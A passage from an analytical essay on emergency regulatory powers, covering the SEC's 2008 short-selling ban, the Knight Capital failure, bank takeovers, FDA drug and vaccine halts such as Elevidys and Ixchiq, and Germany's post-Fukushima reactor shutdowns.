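Congress restricts court review of all these orders in the same way it restricted review of the CFTC's emergency actions in 1983. As in *Sloan*, a short order usually expires before a court can rule on it, so the time limit probably protects companies better than the right to sue.

Even a ten-day halt can do lasting damage. In July 2026 Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC to suspend trading in Chinese companies for ten business days whenever the US government adds them to a national-security list. Securities Lawyer 101's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warned that such a suspension could become "a practical death sentence for a stock". Granting the request would also mean using a power meant to protect investors for foreign policy, which the loose trigger may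 permit.

### The 2008 ban on short selling

On 18 September 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the SEC used its emergency power to ban short selling in about 800 financial companies. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell at all times, could continue to sell short. The exchanges could add companies to the list, which grew to nearly 1,000 and included General Electric and General Motors.

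The argument for the ban was that a bank's share price can affect its survival. Banks depend on short-term loans, and lenders watch the share price for signs of trouble. If short sellers drive the price down, lenders may refuse to renew their loans, and the bank may then have to sell assets at a loss. The fall in price could thus help cause the failure that short sellers were betting on. Economists Markus Brunnermeier and Martin Oehmke later showed in a model that this can happen to a bank already close to its borrowing limits.

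The SEC first set the ban to expire on 2 October, then extended it until three business days after Congress passed a bank rescue law. It ended on 8 October, after 14 trading days.

*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) compared changes in trading between stocks covered by the short-selling ban and similar stocks that traders could still short. Short selling in the large companies covered by the ban fell by about 77%. The gap between buying and selling prices for their shares widened, and their share prices became more erratic during the day. The ban had little effect on the smaller half of companies.

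Bank shares rose sharply when the 2008 short-selling ban began, but the government announced its plan to buy troubled assets from banks at almost the same time. So Boehmer and his colleagues looked separately at the companies that the exchanges added to the ban later, and found little sign that it had raised their share prices.

Beber and Pagano (2013), in *Short-Selling Bans Around the World*, compared daily data on 16,491 stocks in 30 countries from January 2008 to June 2009, using differences in when each country's ban started and ended and which stocks it covered. The bans made shares harder to trade, especially in small companies, and slowed prices' response to bad news. They did not support prices, except possibly for US financial stocks, where the effect of the ban is hard to separate from that of the rescue.

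These studies are strong evidence that the ban damaged trading, but they can't show whether a large bank would have failed without it, which is what officials feared. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, told the *Washington Post* that December that he had acted reluctantly, under intense pressure from the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chairman. They had warned him that without immediate action there might be nothing left to save. He called agreeing to the ban the biggest mistake of his tenure.

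The legal limits on the ban worked better than the ban itself. The SEC did not have to prove that short sellers were causing the trouble, but the order had to end within 30 days, and the SEC let it lapse after 20. Regulators elsewhere still use similar restrictions. Taiwan prohibited short sales below the previous day's closing price from 23 November 2026, its third curb that month, according to Kim (2026), in *대만, 증시 폭락에 비상⋯"전일 종가 미만 공매도 금지"*.

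### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 a faulty computer program nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, before anyone there understood what was wrong. The SEC's 2013 enforcement order describes the failure.

Knight had written new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was starting that day. In late July a technician installed it on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers, and nobody checked the work. The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

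- **8:01 a.m.** Knight's systems began sending staff automatic emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not act on them.
- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. On the eighth, Power Peg started sending orders to the market and did not stop when it had filled the customer's request, because Knight had moved the part of the code that kept count in 2005 and never retested it.
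- **Over the next 45 minutes** staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven working servers. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which made things worse.
- **About 10:15 a.m.** Knight finally stopped the orders.

By then 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of trading. It needed $400 million from outside investors within days, and merged with a competitor the following year.

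The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger, because Knight was buying some stocks and selling others and the index barely moved. The single-stock pauses in force at the time did not apply before 9:45 a.m. They also responded only to large price changes, and a firm can suffer ruinous losses without moving every price by 10%. SEC officials could hardly have diagnosed the problem faster than Knight's own engineers. Only the firm could have stopped the orders in time, and it had no written procedure for doing so.

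The SEC already had a rule aimed at this problem, the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which it adopted in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to run automatic checks on every order before it leaves the firm. The checks must block orders that would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that are obviously wrong in price or size or that duplicate earlier ones. The broker must control the checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them.

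Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The firm paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. Other firms probably learned more from Knight's loss, which was much larger than the penalty. A limit that only appears on a monitoring screen works only if somebody notices it has been exceeded, and in this case each minute of delay was extremely expensive.

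### Taking over a failing bank

Regulators can close an insolvent bank without a prior hearing, as *Fahey* allowed in 1947. The state or federal authority that chartered the bank normally closes it and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver to sell or wind up the business. The owners can sue afterwards. Since 1991, the law has also set a deadline to keep regulators from delaying. Once a bank's capital falls to 2% of its assets, they generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or explain why another course would be better.

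Capital figures can lag far behind a run. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of bonds and a plan to raise new capital. Depositors withdrew $42 billion the next day and had asked for another $100 billion by the morning of 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's review. California's regulator closed the bank that day, and New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on 12 March. Barney Frank, a former congressman on Signature's board, said that regulators wanted to send a message about cryptocurrency. New York's regulator denied this and said the bank had failed to provide reliable data.

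The FDIC insures deposits only up to $250,000, and most of the money at both banks was above that limit. It must also normally resolve a failed bank by the method that costs its insurance fund least. An exception applies if following that rule would have "serious adverse effects" on the economy or financial stability. The Treasury secretary invoked the exception that Sunday, on the recommendation of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, and the government protected every depositor. The halt therefore lasted a weekend for depositors but was permanent for shareholders. In 1933 Roosevelt had closed every bank before guaranteeing any of them. *Digital Bank Holidays* (Allen, 2024) revived the idea of a bank holiday as a way to gain time, now that depositors can withdraw money by phone.

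Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 covers other large financial companies, such as the parent companies of banks. Congress wrote it after Lehman's bankruptcy, and it puts a court hearing before the takeover:

1. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC recommend a takeover, each by a two-thirds vote. For some companies another agency takes the FDIC's place.
2. The Treasury secretary consults the president, then decides whether the company is in default or in danger of it, and whether its failure would seriously harm financial stability.
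3. If the company's board agrees, the FDIC takes over. If not, the secretary files a secret petition with the federal district court in Washington.
4. The company can oppose the petition at a closed hearing. The judge asks only whether it was arbitrary to conclude that the company is a financial company and that it is in default or in danger of default.
5. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours, the petition succeeds automatically.

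The company can appeal, but the court can't stay the takeover during the appeal. The secrecy addresses Justice Jackson's concern in *Fahey* about the damage a public investigation does. The company gets a hearing before the takeover, but probably not a very searching one, because 24 hours is very little time to examine the books of a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. If the judge runs out of time, the takeover is in effect approved.

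### Clear triggers or wide discretion

Phrases such as "serious adverse effects" give officials wide discretion. Saffarini (2025), in *Judicial Review of Emergency Powers in Banking and Financial Regulation*, argued that agencies have used emergency powers without a real emergency, and that a stronger threat of court review would deter this. Menon (2026), in *Clarity Before Crisis*, replied that courts are too slow to help during a panic. Regulators who fear losing in court later may also hesitate when they most need to act. This fear has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

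Courts can take years to rule on emergency actions, as they did after the government's rescue of the insurer AIG. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent AIG $85 billion and the government took a 79.9% stake in the company. The lending law requires only "unusual and exigent" circumstances and has no provision for taking shares. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had exceeded its powers, but awarded shareholders nothing. Two years later an appeals court threw out that finding, ruling that the shareholders had no right to sue over the government's stake.

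Menon wants Congress to create "legible emergency powers", with factual triggers, a defined set of tools, and openness from the moment officials act. His best example is the Defense Production Act of 1950. The president can control the civilian distribution of a material only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without severe disruption to the civilian market. Menon accepts that triggers like these would sometimes prevent regulators from acting, in return for letting them act confidently when the conditions were met.

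He also rejects the argument that Congress should leave the details to agency experts. He says presidents now have more control over those experts and Congress can hire its own.

His other main example, the Stafford Act, is less convincing. The act, which governs disaster relief, lists hurricanes, earthquakes and other natural catastrophes, but it also lets the president declare an "emergency" whenever he determines that federal help is needed to save lives or protect property. That standard is hardly more precise than "unusual and exigent".

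Defenders of wide discretion can point out that Congress is bad at predicting the next crisis. It defined an emergency for the SEC in 1990 mainly with the 1987 crash in mind, then widened the definition after the September 11 attacks closed the markets. A published trigger may also change behaviour. A bank that knows when the government will rescue it can take more risk, and depositors who know the figure at which regulators will close their bank may run as the bank approaches it, much as the investors Chen describes sell ahead of a threshold.

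These objections apply mainly to the trigger. Congress can set how long an order lasts, who must agree to it and what officials must publish, without knowing what the next crisis will look like. The SEC's emergency power combines a broad trigger with a firm limit of 30 days. In 2008 that limit mattered more than the definition of an emergency, because few people doubted that there was one. The dispute was over whether banning short sales would help.

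## 1997 to 2025: drug regulators between asking and ordering

The SEC banned short sales in hundreds of companies overnight, but the FDA rarely issues such an order for a medicine already on sale. It usually asks the maker to stop, and companies "almost always comply", according to WBUR's *Cambridge-based gene therapy maker Sarepta tells FDA it won't halt shipments* (2025).

If a company refuses an FDA request, the agency can issue an order the same day for some products, but for others it may face years of proceedings while the product stays in pharmacies.

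### From a warning label to a withdrawal

The mildest tool is a warning to doctors and patients. Until 2007 the FDA had to negotiate the wording of a drug's label with its maker. Congress then let it order new safety warnings, and also let it restrict distribution, for instance by allowing only certified doctors and pharmacies to supply a risky drug. Both measures leave the product on the market. The heavier tools stop something:

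| Tool | Effect | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | Delays or stops a trial | Heads of FDA review divisions |
| Requested halt or recall | Stops shipments or retrieves stock, if the company agrees | FDA officials |
| Ordered recall | Retrieves stock already delivered | The FDA, for some products only |
| Suspension of a biologic's licence | Makes further shipments illegal at once | Head of the FDA's biologics centre |
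| Suspension of an ordinary drug's approval | Makes further sales illegal at once | The health secretary in person |
| Withdrawal | Ends the approval, normally after the chance of a hearing | The FDA |

Biologics are medicines that come from living things, such as vaccines, antibodies and gene therapies. The FDA can suspend a biologic's licence when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that there are grounds to revoke the licence and that these make the product a danger to health. The commissioner has delegated this decision to the director of the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research. One FDA official can therefore suspend a vaccine's licence, whereas suspending approval of a pill like phenformin requires a cabinet member to find an imminent hazard.

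The rule on suspending biologics does not provide for a hearing; only the related rule on revocation does, as Morgan Lewis' *Vaccine Suspension* (2025) explains. A statute gives makers of ordinary drugs an expedited hearing, but the government's *Defendants' Supplemental Brief* (2026), filed in a case involving Louisiana, describes that hearing as being about whether to withdraw the approval. On that reading, the suspension stays in force while the company contests permanent withdrawal.

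### Clinical holds

A clinical hold is an order to delay a planned trial or suspend one under way. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, researchers may not recruit new patients to a trial on hold. They should take current patients off the drug unless the FDA allows treatment to continue for the patients' safety.

The FDA can impose a hold on an early trial if participants would face an "unreasonable and significant" risk, if the investigators are unqualified, or if the information the investigators received about the drug is misleading or incomplete. It can also impose one if it has too little information to judge the risk. It can stop a later trial on any of these grounds, or because the design clearly can't answer the trial's question. Lack of information is an unusually easy ground to meet. In 2001 the NRC's staff believed they needed proof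 of danger before closing Davis-Besse, whereas a drug company has to supply evidence of safety before anyone takes the drug.

Before imposing a clinical hold, the FDA must try to resolve the problem through discussion, unless patients are in immediate and serious danger. The agency reports in its guidance that most potential holds are resolved this way. If talks fail, a division director can impose the hold by telephone, and the agency then has 30 days to send written reasons (FDA, 2018).

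Congress wrote much of the FDA's practice on clinical holds into law in November 1997. It also required the FDA to answer within 30 days when a company asks for a hold to end (FDA, 1998). The 30 days begin only when the company has responded to every problem the FDA identified. The FDA can still refuse, so the deadline does not limit how long a hold can last.

On 13 September 1999, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave Jesse Gelsinger a gene therapy carried by a modified cold virus. Gelsinger was 18 and had an inherited liver disorder that he controlled with diet and medicine. He died four days later. The trial stopped, and the FDA also halted two trials by the drug company Schering-Plough that used similar viruses.

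FDA inspectors then found that the Pennsylvania researchers had treated Gelsinger although his blood ammonia was above the trial's limit. The researchers had also failed to properly report some earlier patients' side effects, and the consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. In January 2000 the FDA put all of the institute's human trials on hold. It now had concerns about the researchers as well as the virus, and it had the power to widen its orders accordingly. But most of the misconduct had happened before Gelsinger's death, and the FDA found it only by investigating afterwards.

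### What the FDA can order recalled

In 2010 the FDA could order recalls of infant formula, medical devices, human tissue products and tobacco, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FDA's Authority to Recall Products*. A 2003 FDA guidance document, quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, also lists biologics. Congress added other foods in January 2011, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*. It added controlled drugs such as opioids in 2018 and cosmetics in 2022.

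The large remaining gap in the FDA's recall powers is that it cannot order recalls of ordinary medicines. If the maker of a blood pressure pill or a cough syrup refuses a recall, the agency has to seize the stock through the courts, seek an injunction or begin withdrawing the drug's approval. Representative Rosa DeLauro proposed a Recall Unsafe Drugs Act after a dispute over Hyland's, a maker of homeopathic products. She complained of the "arduous legal process" the FDA would otherwise face, but her bill did not become law.

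The FDA's power over food recalls shows how the ability to give an order can strengthen a request. The agency must first invite the company to recall the food voluntarily. If the company refuses, the FDA can order it to stop distribution and must offer a hearing within two days. In 2013 the FDA invited a pet treat maker and a supplement company to recall products, and both complied. It first ordered a food recall in April 2018, when a Nevada company would not recall products containing kratom, a plant sold as a supplement, after tests found salmonella.

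### Vioxx and Tysabri

Merck began selling Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, in 1999. The next year a large trial found more heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The FDA wanted a stronger label but had to negotiate it with Merck, and the new wording did not appear until April 2002.

A placebo-controlled trial settled the question by finding about twice as many heart attacks and strokes on Vioxx, with the difference emerging after 18 months. Merck told the FDA and withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004 without the agency asking it to. About two million people were taking the drug at the time. David Graham, an FDA scientist, later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 serious cases of heart disease in the United States. His figure depends on applying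 trial risks to millions of ordinary users, but even a fraction of it would mean that the delay in withdrawing the drug seriously harmed many people. Anger over Vioxx helped produce the 2007 law on labels and restricted distribution.

A company's decision to withdraw a drug also sets no conditions for resuming sales. In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market. Merck, which by then faced thousands of lawsuits, never brought it back.

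Tysabri, an antibody for multiple sclerosis, returned to the market after a suspension. The FDA had approved it in November 2004 based on one year's trial results. On 28 February 2005 its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, stopped sales after two patients developed PML, a rare brain infection that killed one of them. The FDA put the trials on hold. Doctors then examined about 3,000 people who had taken the drug in trials and found one more case, which put the risk at roughly 1 in 1,000 after about 18 months of treatment.

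That was a serious risk, but the drug also cut relapses by about two thirds, and patients told the FDA they wanted to make the choice themselves. The agency let trials resume in February 2006 and sales in June. It required every prescriber, infusion centre and patient to register, and required doctors to check patients for signs of PML three and six months after the first dose and every six months after that. The 15-month halt was useful because the companies and the FDA spent the time measuring the risk, and because restricted distribution gave the FDA an alternative to a ban.

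### Makena and the 2022 reform

In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth. This kind of approval rests on early evidence that a drug will probably help, and the maker has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. That trial ended in 2018 and found no benefit. About 11% of the women in both groups, those who received the drug and those who didn't, gave birth before 35 weeks.

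In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena. The company demanded a hearing, which took place two years later, and the outside advisers voted 14 to 1 against the drug. The company then offered to stop selling Makena but wanted several months to wind down. The commissioner refused and ended the approval on 6 April 2023, two and a half years after the proposal.

Makena remained on sale throughout. The imminent hazard clause was little use against a drug whose main fault was that it didn't work. Regulators rarely withdraw a drug for lack of effectiveness, and doing so may require a slow hearing, as Citeline's *Amylyx's ALS Pledge Vs. FDA's Obscure Withdrawal Authority* pointed out about a different medicine.

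Congress changed the procedure for accelerated approvals in December 2022. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a product. To withdraw an accelerated approval, it must explain its reasons, accept public comments, offer a meeting with the commissioner or a deputy, and allow a written appeal. The company can also ask for an advisory committee in some cases. This procedure replaces a trial-like hearing, but BioPharma Dive noted in 2025 that it still weakens the FDA's position. The faster procedure does not apply to products with full approval.

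### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, along with low platelet counts, and one had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses, so the known rate was less than one case per million. The agencies worried that doctors might treat the clots with heparin, the usual drug, which could make clots of this kind worse.

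The pause was only a recommendation, but states, pharmacies and federal vaccination sites all followed it. The government owned the doses and the vaccine had only an emergency authorisation, which the FDA could revoke. The company also delayed its European launch.

Nobody had set conditions for restarting. The CDC's outside advisers met on 14 April and put off a vote because they had too little information. By their next meeting, on 23 April, doctors had reported 15 confirmed cases and three deaths after almost 8 million doses. All 15 patients were women. The rate was about 7 per million doses for women aged 18 to 49 and 0.9 per million for older women.

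CDC staff compared these risks with the expected benefits and estimated that a million doses given to women under 50 would cause about 7 cases of clotting but prevent 56 intensive care admissions and 6 deaths from Covid-19. The benefits were far larger for women over 50. The advisers voted 10 to 4, with one abstention, to resume vaccination for all adults. A minority wanted a stronger warning or a limit for younger women, who could easily get other vaccines. The FDA added a warning about the clots, and the agencies ended the ten-day pause that evening.

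Pollsters tried to measure the effect on confidence. YouGov found that the share of Americans who thought the vaccine was safe fell from 52% to 37% within days. In late April the health research group KFF found that 46% were confident in its safety, compared with 69% for each of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

The evidence on how the pause affected vaccination in general is mixed. KFF found that 64% of adults had had a dose or wanted one as soon as possible, up from 61% in March, but about a fifth of unvaccinated people said the news had changed their mind in some way. In an Axios-Ipsos poll, almost nine in ten of those who had heard of the pause called it responsible. Critics pointed out that daily vaccinations peaked at about 3.4 million in the week of the announcement and then fell steadily. But the most eager people had already had their injections by then, and Johnson & Johnson had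 supplied under 5% of all doses.

The damage to this one vaccine's reputation is well established, but a wider effect is not. The whole country paused at once, which left no comparison group, and news of the clots would have frightened people even without a pause.

Later data made the concern look more justified. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases and nine deaths, a little over three cases per million doses. That May it limited the vaccine to adults who could not or would not take a different one. The ten-day pause had allowed time to find cases and warn doctors, but it was too short to establish how dangerous the vaccine was.

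### Elevidys: a company says no

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a fatal muscle-wasting disease that mainly affects boys. Sarepta Therapeutics makes Elevidys, the only approved gene therapy for it. In 2024 the FDA gave Elevidys full approval for patients who can walk and accelerated approval for those who cannot, over objections from its staff. Warnings about the treatment circulated for months before the FDA acted, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sarepta's Duchenne Therapy Sparked Fears Even Before FDA's Order* (2025).

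Two teenage boys, both unable to walk, died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, Sarepta's therapy for a muscle disease. In June 2025 Sarepta stopped shipments for patients who could not walk. A 51-year-old man then died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy for another muscle disease. On 18 July, FDA leaders asked the company to stop all Elevidys shipments that day, and it refused. The agency announced the refusal, put the related trials on hold and revoked a designation that could have sped up reviews of Sarepta's other products.

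Sarepta (2025) told patients it had first learned of the request from the media. It argued that there was no new safety information about patients who could walk, and that the man had received a different product at a different dose. The company wrote that families and their doctors should make the choice.

pharmaphorum's *Sarepta resists as FDA seeks pause on Elevidys use* called such defiance "vanishingly rare". Analysts at William Blair thought a forced withdrawal "could take years", as BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta's Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle* reported. That is true of a withdrawal. But Elevidys is a biologic, so the FDA could also have suspended its licence immediately or, as pharmaphorum noted, ordered a recall.

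The FDA didn't need to order a halt, because Sarepta stopped shipping Elevidys four days after the agency asked. Its chief executive, Doug Ingram, cited the need for a "positive working relationship" with the FDA, according to Beaney (2025), in *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*. The company's shares had fallen more than 35% on the Friday of the request, and it needed the agency's goodwill for its new safety label and its other trials. A company with one product and no plans for another would have had less to lose by refusing.

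The FDA meanwhile investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and concluded that Elevidys had not caused it. On 28 July it recommended that shipments resume for patients who can walk. Tyer (2025), in *Amid FDA turmoil Sarepta's gene therapy worries begin to ease*, linked the reversal to the agency's statement that "the patient community is an important voice". Vinay Prasad, the biologics director, resigned on 29 July after a campaign against him by activists close to the president, but returned within weeks.

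The FDA's defence is that three people had died after treatments using the same virus, and that a short pause let it check whether smaller boys were also at risk. In November the FDA removed the approval for patients who cannot walk, added its most prominent warning and required a safety study of about 200 patients. It left the treatment available to boys who can walk, which supports Sarepta's main point. The evidence in July probably justified an investigation, but it would have been weak grounds for an order covering every patient.

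### Ixchiq: one day from request to order

Five weeks later Prasad's office did give an order, about the vaccine Ixchiq. Ixchiq uses a weakened live virus to protect against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that causes fever and severe joint pain. The French company Valneva won accelerated approval for it in November 2023. In May 2025, after reports of serious reactions in older people, the FDA and the CDC recommended a pause for people aged 60 and over. The FDA lifted the pause on 6 August, adding new warnings and limiting the vaccine to people at high risk of exposure (FDA, 2025).

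On 15 August FDA staff searched the national database of vaccine reactions again and found four more serious reports. On 21 August they asked Valneva whether it would stop distribution, and the company did not indicate that it would. The FDA suspended the licence by telephone and letter the next day. Valneva had to notify every distributor it had supplied in the previous 60 days, and further shipments could bring criminal penalties.

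In *Suspension of Biologics License 1909*, Prasad counted 32 serious cases, including three deaths, among roughly 51,000 doses. Tests found the vaccine virus in one of the patients who died. Three of the four new reports concerned people in their seventies and eighties, whom the August label already covered. Prasad relied mostly on the fourth, about a 55-year-old man with possible meningitis or encephalitis, as added evidence that younger people were also at risk. FDA staff already knew of six serious cases in people under 65 when they approved the August label.

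Prasad also cited an estimate of the vaccine's effects on people travelling to a severe outbreak like the one on the island of La Réunion. The table gives figures per 100,000 doses. The last column comes from dividing the reports in his memo by the doses given in each age group:

| Trip and age | Hospital stays prevented | Serious reactions assumed | Serious reactions reported |
|---|---|---|---|
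| Up to 4 weeks, under 65 | 7 | 485 | 21 |
| Up to 4 weeks, 65 and over | 37 | 250 | 136 |
| 6 months, under 65 | 41 | 485 | 21 |
| 6 months, 65 and over | 220 | 250 | 136 |

The vaccine does more harm than good in every row at the assumed rates, but does more good than harm for six-month stays at the reported rates. Prasad rightly observed that reports usually miss some cases. The estimate also assumed that the vaccine was 97% effective, which no trial had confirmed. The argument against vaccinating short-term travellers is therefore strong, but whether to stop all use depends heavily on how many reactions went unreported.

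Fierce Pharma's *FDA does a 180, suspending use of Valneva's chikungunya vaccine* reported that Valneva called the suspension "sudden" and said the new cases resembled those it had already seen. The European Medicines Agency had lifted its restriction on the vaccine's use in older people in July, according to CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*. In *FDA Vaccine Suspensions*, Boiani, Dow and colleagues saw the suspension as part of a harder line on vaccines under a health secretary who had long opposed them, and warned that unpredictable decisions would discourage investment.

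Valneva formally contested the suspension. Five months later it was still waiting for an answer when the FDA put its trial application on hold over a new report from abroad about a younger adult who had received three vaccines together. Valneva then gave up its US licence (Valneva, 2026), and the FDA revoked it on 29 January. The agency also released the company from its required studies (FDA, *Biologics License Voluntary Revocation/Release of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitment*, 2026), including a randomised trial with at least 10,000 vaccinated people that could have answered Prasad's questions about safety and effectiveness.

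### Why the two companies fared differently

The FDA could have used the same suspension power against either company. Duchenne patients had no other gene therapy, and an organised movement spoke for them. Travellers had a second chikungunya vaccine, and most faced little risk from the disease. Those are good reasons to treat the products differently, and Califano weighed similar reasons for phenformin. The biologics rule does not require such a comparison, although Prasad made one for Ixchiq.

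The order also changed who gained from delay. While Sarepta was refusing, it could keep shipping, and the FDA had to decide what to do next. Once the FDA suspended Ixchiq, Valneva lost sales every day the agency spent considering the company's reply. Morgan Lewis expects this to give the FDA "formidable" leverage in later negotiations, since biologics makers now know that an order can follow a request within a day.

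Morgan Lewis also expects companies to sue. In *Vanda v. FDA*, a federal appeals court recently overturned the agency's refusal to give a drug company a hearing. Valneva would have been unlikely to bring the first challenge, because Ixchiq made up just €7.5 million of its €91 million in worldwide product sales in the first half of 2025, according to BioPharma Dive. Most of the Ixchiq sales came from the outbreak on La Réunion.

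## 2011 to 2022: reactor shutdowns after Fukushima, their legality and their cost

When the FDA suspended Ixchiq, travellers could still get another vaccine. But a government that closes many of its reactors at once has to replace their electricity immediately, and the replacement has its own risks.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and three reactors melted down. Within a week German authorities had ordered the country's oldest reactors to stop for three months. Japan's prime minister had no legal power to close another plant he was worried about, so he asked its owner to do it. Fourteen months after the accident, every reactor in Japan was off.

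### Germany's three-month order

In December 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the lives of Germany's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. On 15 March 2011 she announced that the seven reactors that had started up by 1980 would shut down for three months, which the government called a "moratorium", while experts reviewed their safety. An eighth reactor, Krümmel, was already offline and stayed that way.

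German states supervise reactors on the federal government's behalf, so the federal environment ministry asked the states to issue the orders and told them to use section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. This clause lets a supervisory authority act against a condition that breaches the law or the plant's licence, or that could endanger life, health or property through radiation. The authority can stop a plant temporarily, but permanently only if the plant has no valid licence.

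It was hard to show that the legal condition for a shutdown had been met, because the reactors had valid licences and the tsunami in Japan had revealed no new defect in any of them. The federal ministry argued that a suspicion of danger was enough. In March 1979, by contrast, the NRC could point to a specific error in the calculations for the reactors it closed.

On 18 March, Hesse's environment ministry ordered the two reactors at Biblis, on the Rhine, to shut down. An inquiry by the state parliament, the Hessischer Landtag, later reported that the federal government had not coordinated the substance of the decision with the ministry, and that events in Japan did not apply directly to Biblis. In its order, the ministry did not use a better argument available from studies finished in 2002, which had examined how older reactors would withstand a terrorist attack with an aircraft and had included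 Biblis B as a reference plant.

### Why the Biblis order was unlawful

RWE, the owner, switched off Biblis A immediately (Biblis B was already down for scheduled work) and then sued. On 27 February 2013 the Higher Administrative Court of Hesse ruled for the company because the ministry had not properly heard RWE before issuing the order and had exceeded its discretion, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*.

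Hesse tried to appeal, but the Federal Administrative Court refused on 20 December 2013, according to Gärditz's legal commentary *Relevanz von Verfahrensfehlern und Anlagensicherheit*. The court was not persuaded by Hesse's reasons for failing to hear RWE. The missing hearing was enough to make the order unlawful, so the refusal does little to clarify how much evidence of danger section 19(3) requires.

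A US regulator might have overcome the first objection, that RWE was not heard before the order, because US law often allows the hearing to come later. German law also lets an authority skip the hearing when delay would be dangerous. But Hesse had a week between the accident and its order, and would have struggled to argue that waiting a few more days for RWE's reply about Biblis was too dangerous.

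RWE won its case too late to restart any of the reactors. The government decided in May 2011 to make the three-month halt permanent for all eight, and parliament passed the law that summer, before any court could rule on the halt.

### Two sets of claims

The permanent closures had a much stronger legal basis than the moratorium because parliament had enacted them. The Thirteenth Act Amending the Atomic Energy Act, of 31 July 2011, ended operation of the eight reactors and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

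E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law as an expropriation. In its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court made an exception to let Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, rely on the right to property. The court upheld most of the law. It held that the phase-out was not an expropriation, because the state had not acquired anything, and that parliament could withdraw the 2010 extension without compensation.

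But the law partly violated the right to property, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) explains. A 2002 phase-out law had allotted each plant an amount of electricity it could still generate. Under the amendment, RWE and Vattenfall could no longer use their full allotments within their own companies. Some owners had also invested in their plants after the 2010 extension, trusting that it would last.

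Parliament tried to fix this in 2018, but its amendment never took effect, as the Federal Constitutional Court's *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) records. In 2021 the government settled with the plant operators for about €2.43 billion. Roughly €2.3 billion of that was for electricity they could no longer generate, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*. At the agreed rate of €33.22 per megawatt-hour, that paid for about 69 million megawatt-hours, half of what all 17 reactors produced in 2010.

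The sums that three of the companies sought for the temporary halt were separate and much smaller:

| Company | Sought for the 2011 moratorium | Received for the phase-out, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | – | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €235 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | €261 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | €382 million | €42.5 million |

EnBW lost its case for damages. The court noted that in April 2011 the company had questioned whether the moratorium was legal but said it would not sue, according to World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim*. E.ON lost in July 2016 for a similar reason. Deutsche Welle's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (2016) reported that the judge said E.ON could have challenged the closures immediately. E.ON argued that its plants would have been offline just as long during such a challenge.

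E.ON's argument has some merit, since RWE waited almost two years for a ruling. But under German law a suit normally suspends an order unless the authority has declared it immediately enforceable, so suing early might have let E.ON keep its reactors running. E.ON appealed. Deutsche Welle's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reported that RWE, which had sued at once, had a fair chance of settling for less than it wanted. Under the 2021 agreement, all the companies dropped their pending lawsuits.

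The rulings against EnBW and E.ON encourage owners to challenge every emergency order straight away. A company that cooperates during a crisis, perhaps to stay on good terms with its regulator, may give up its claim.

### The request to close Hamaoka

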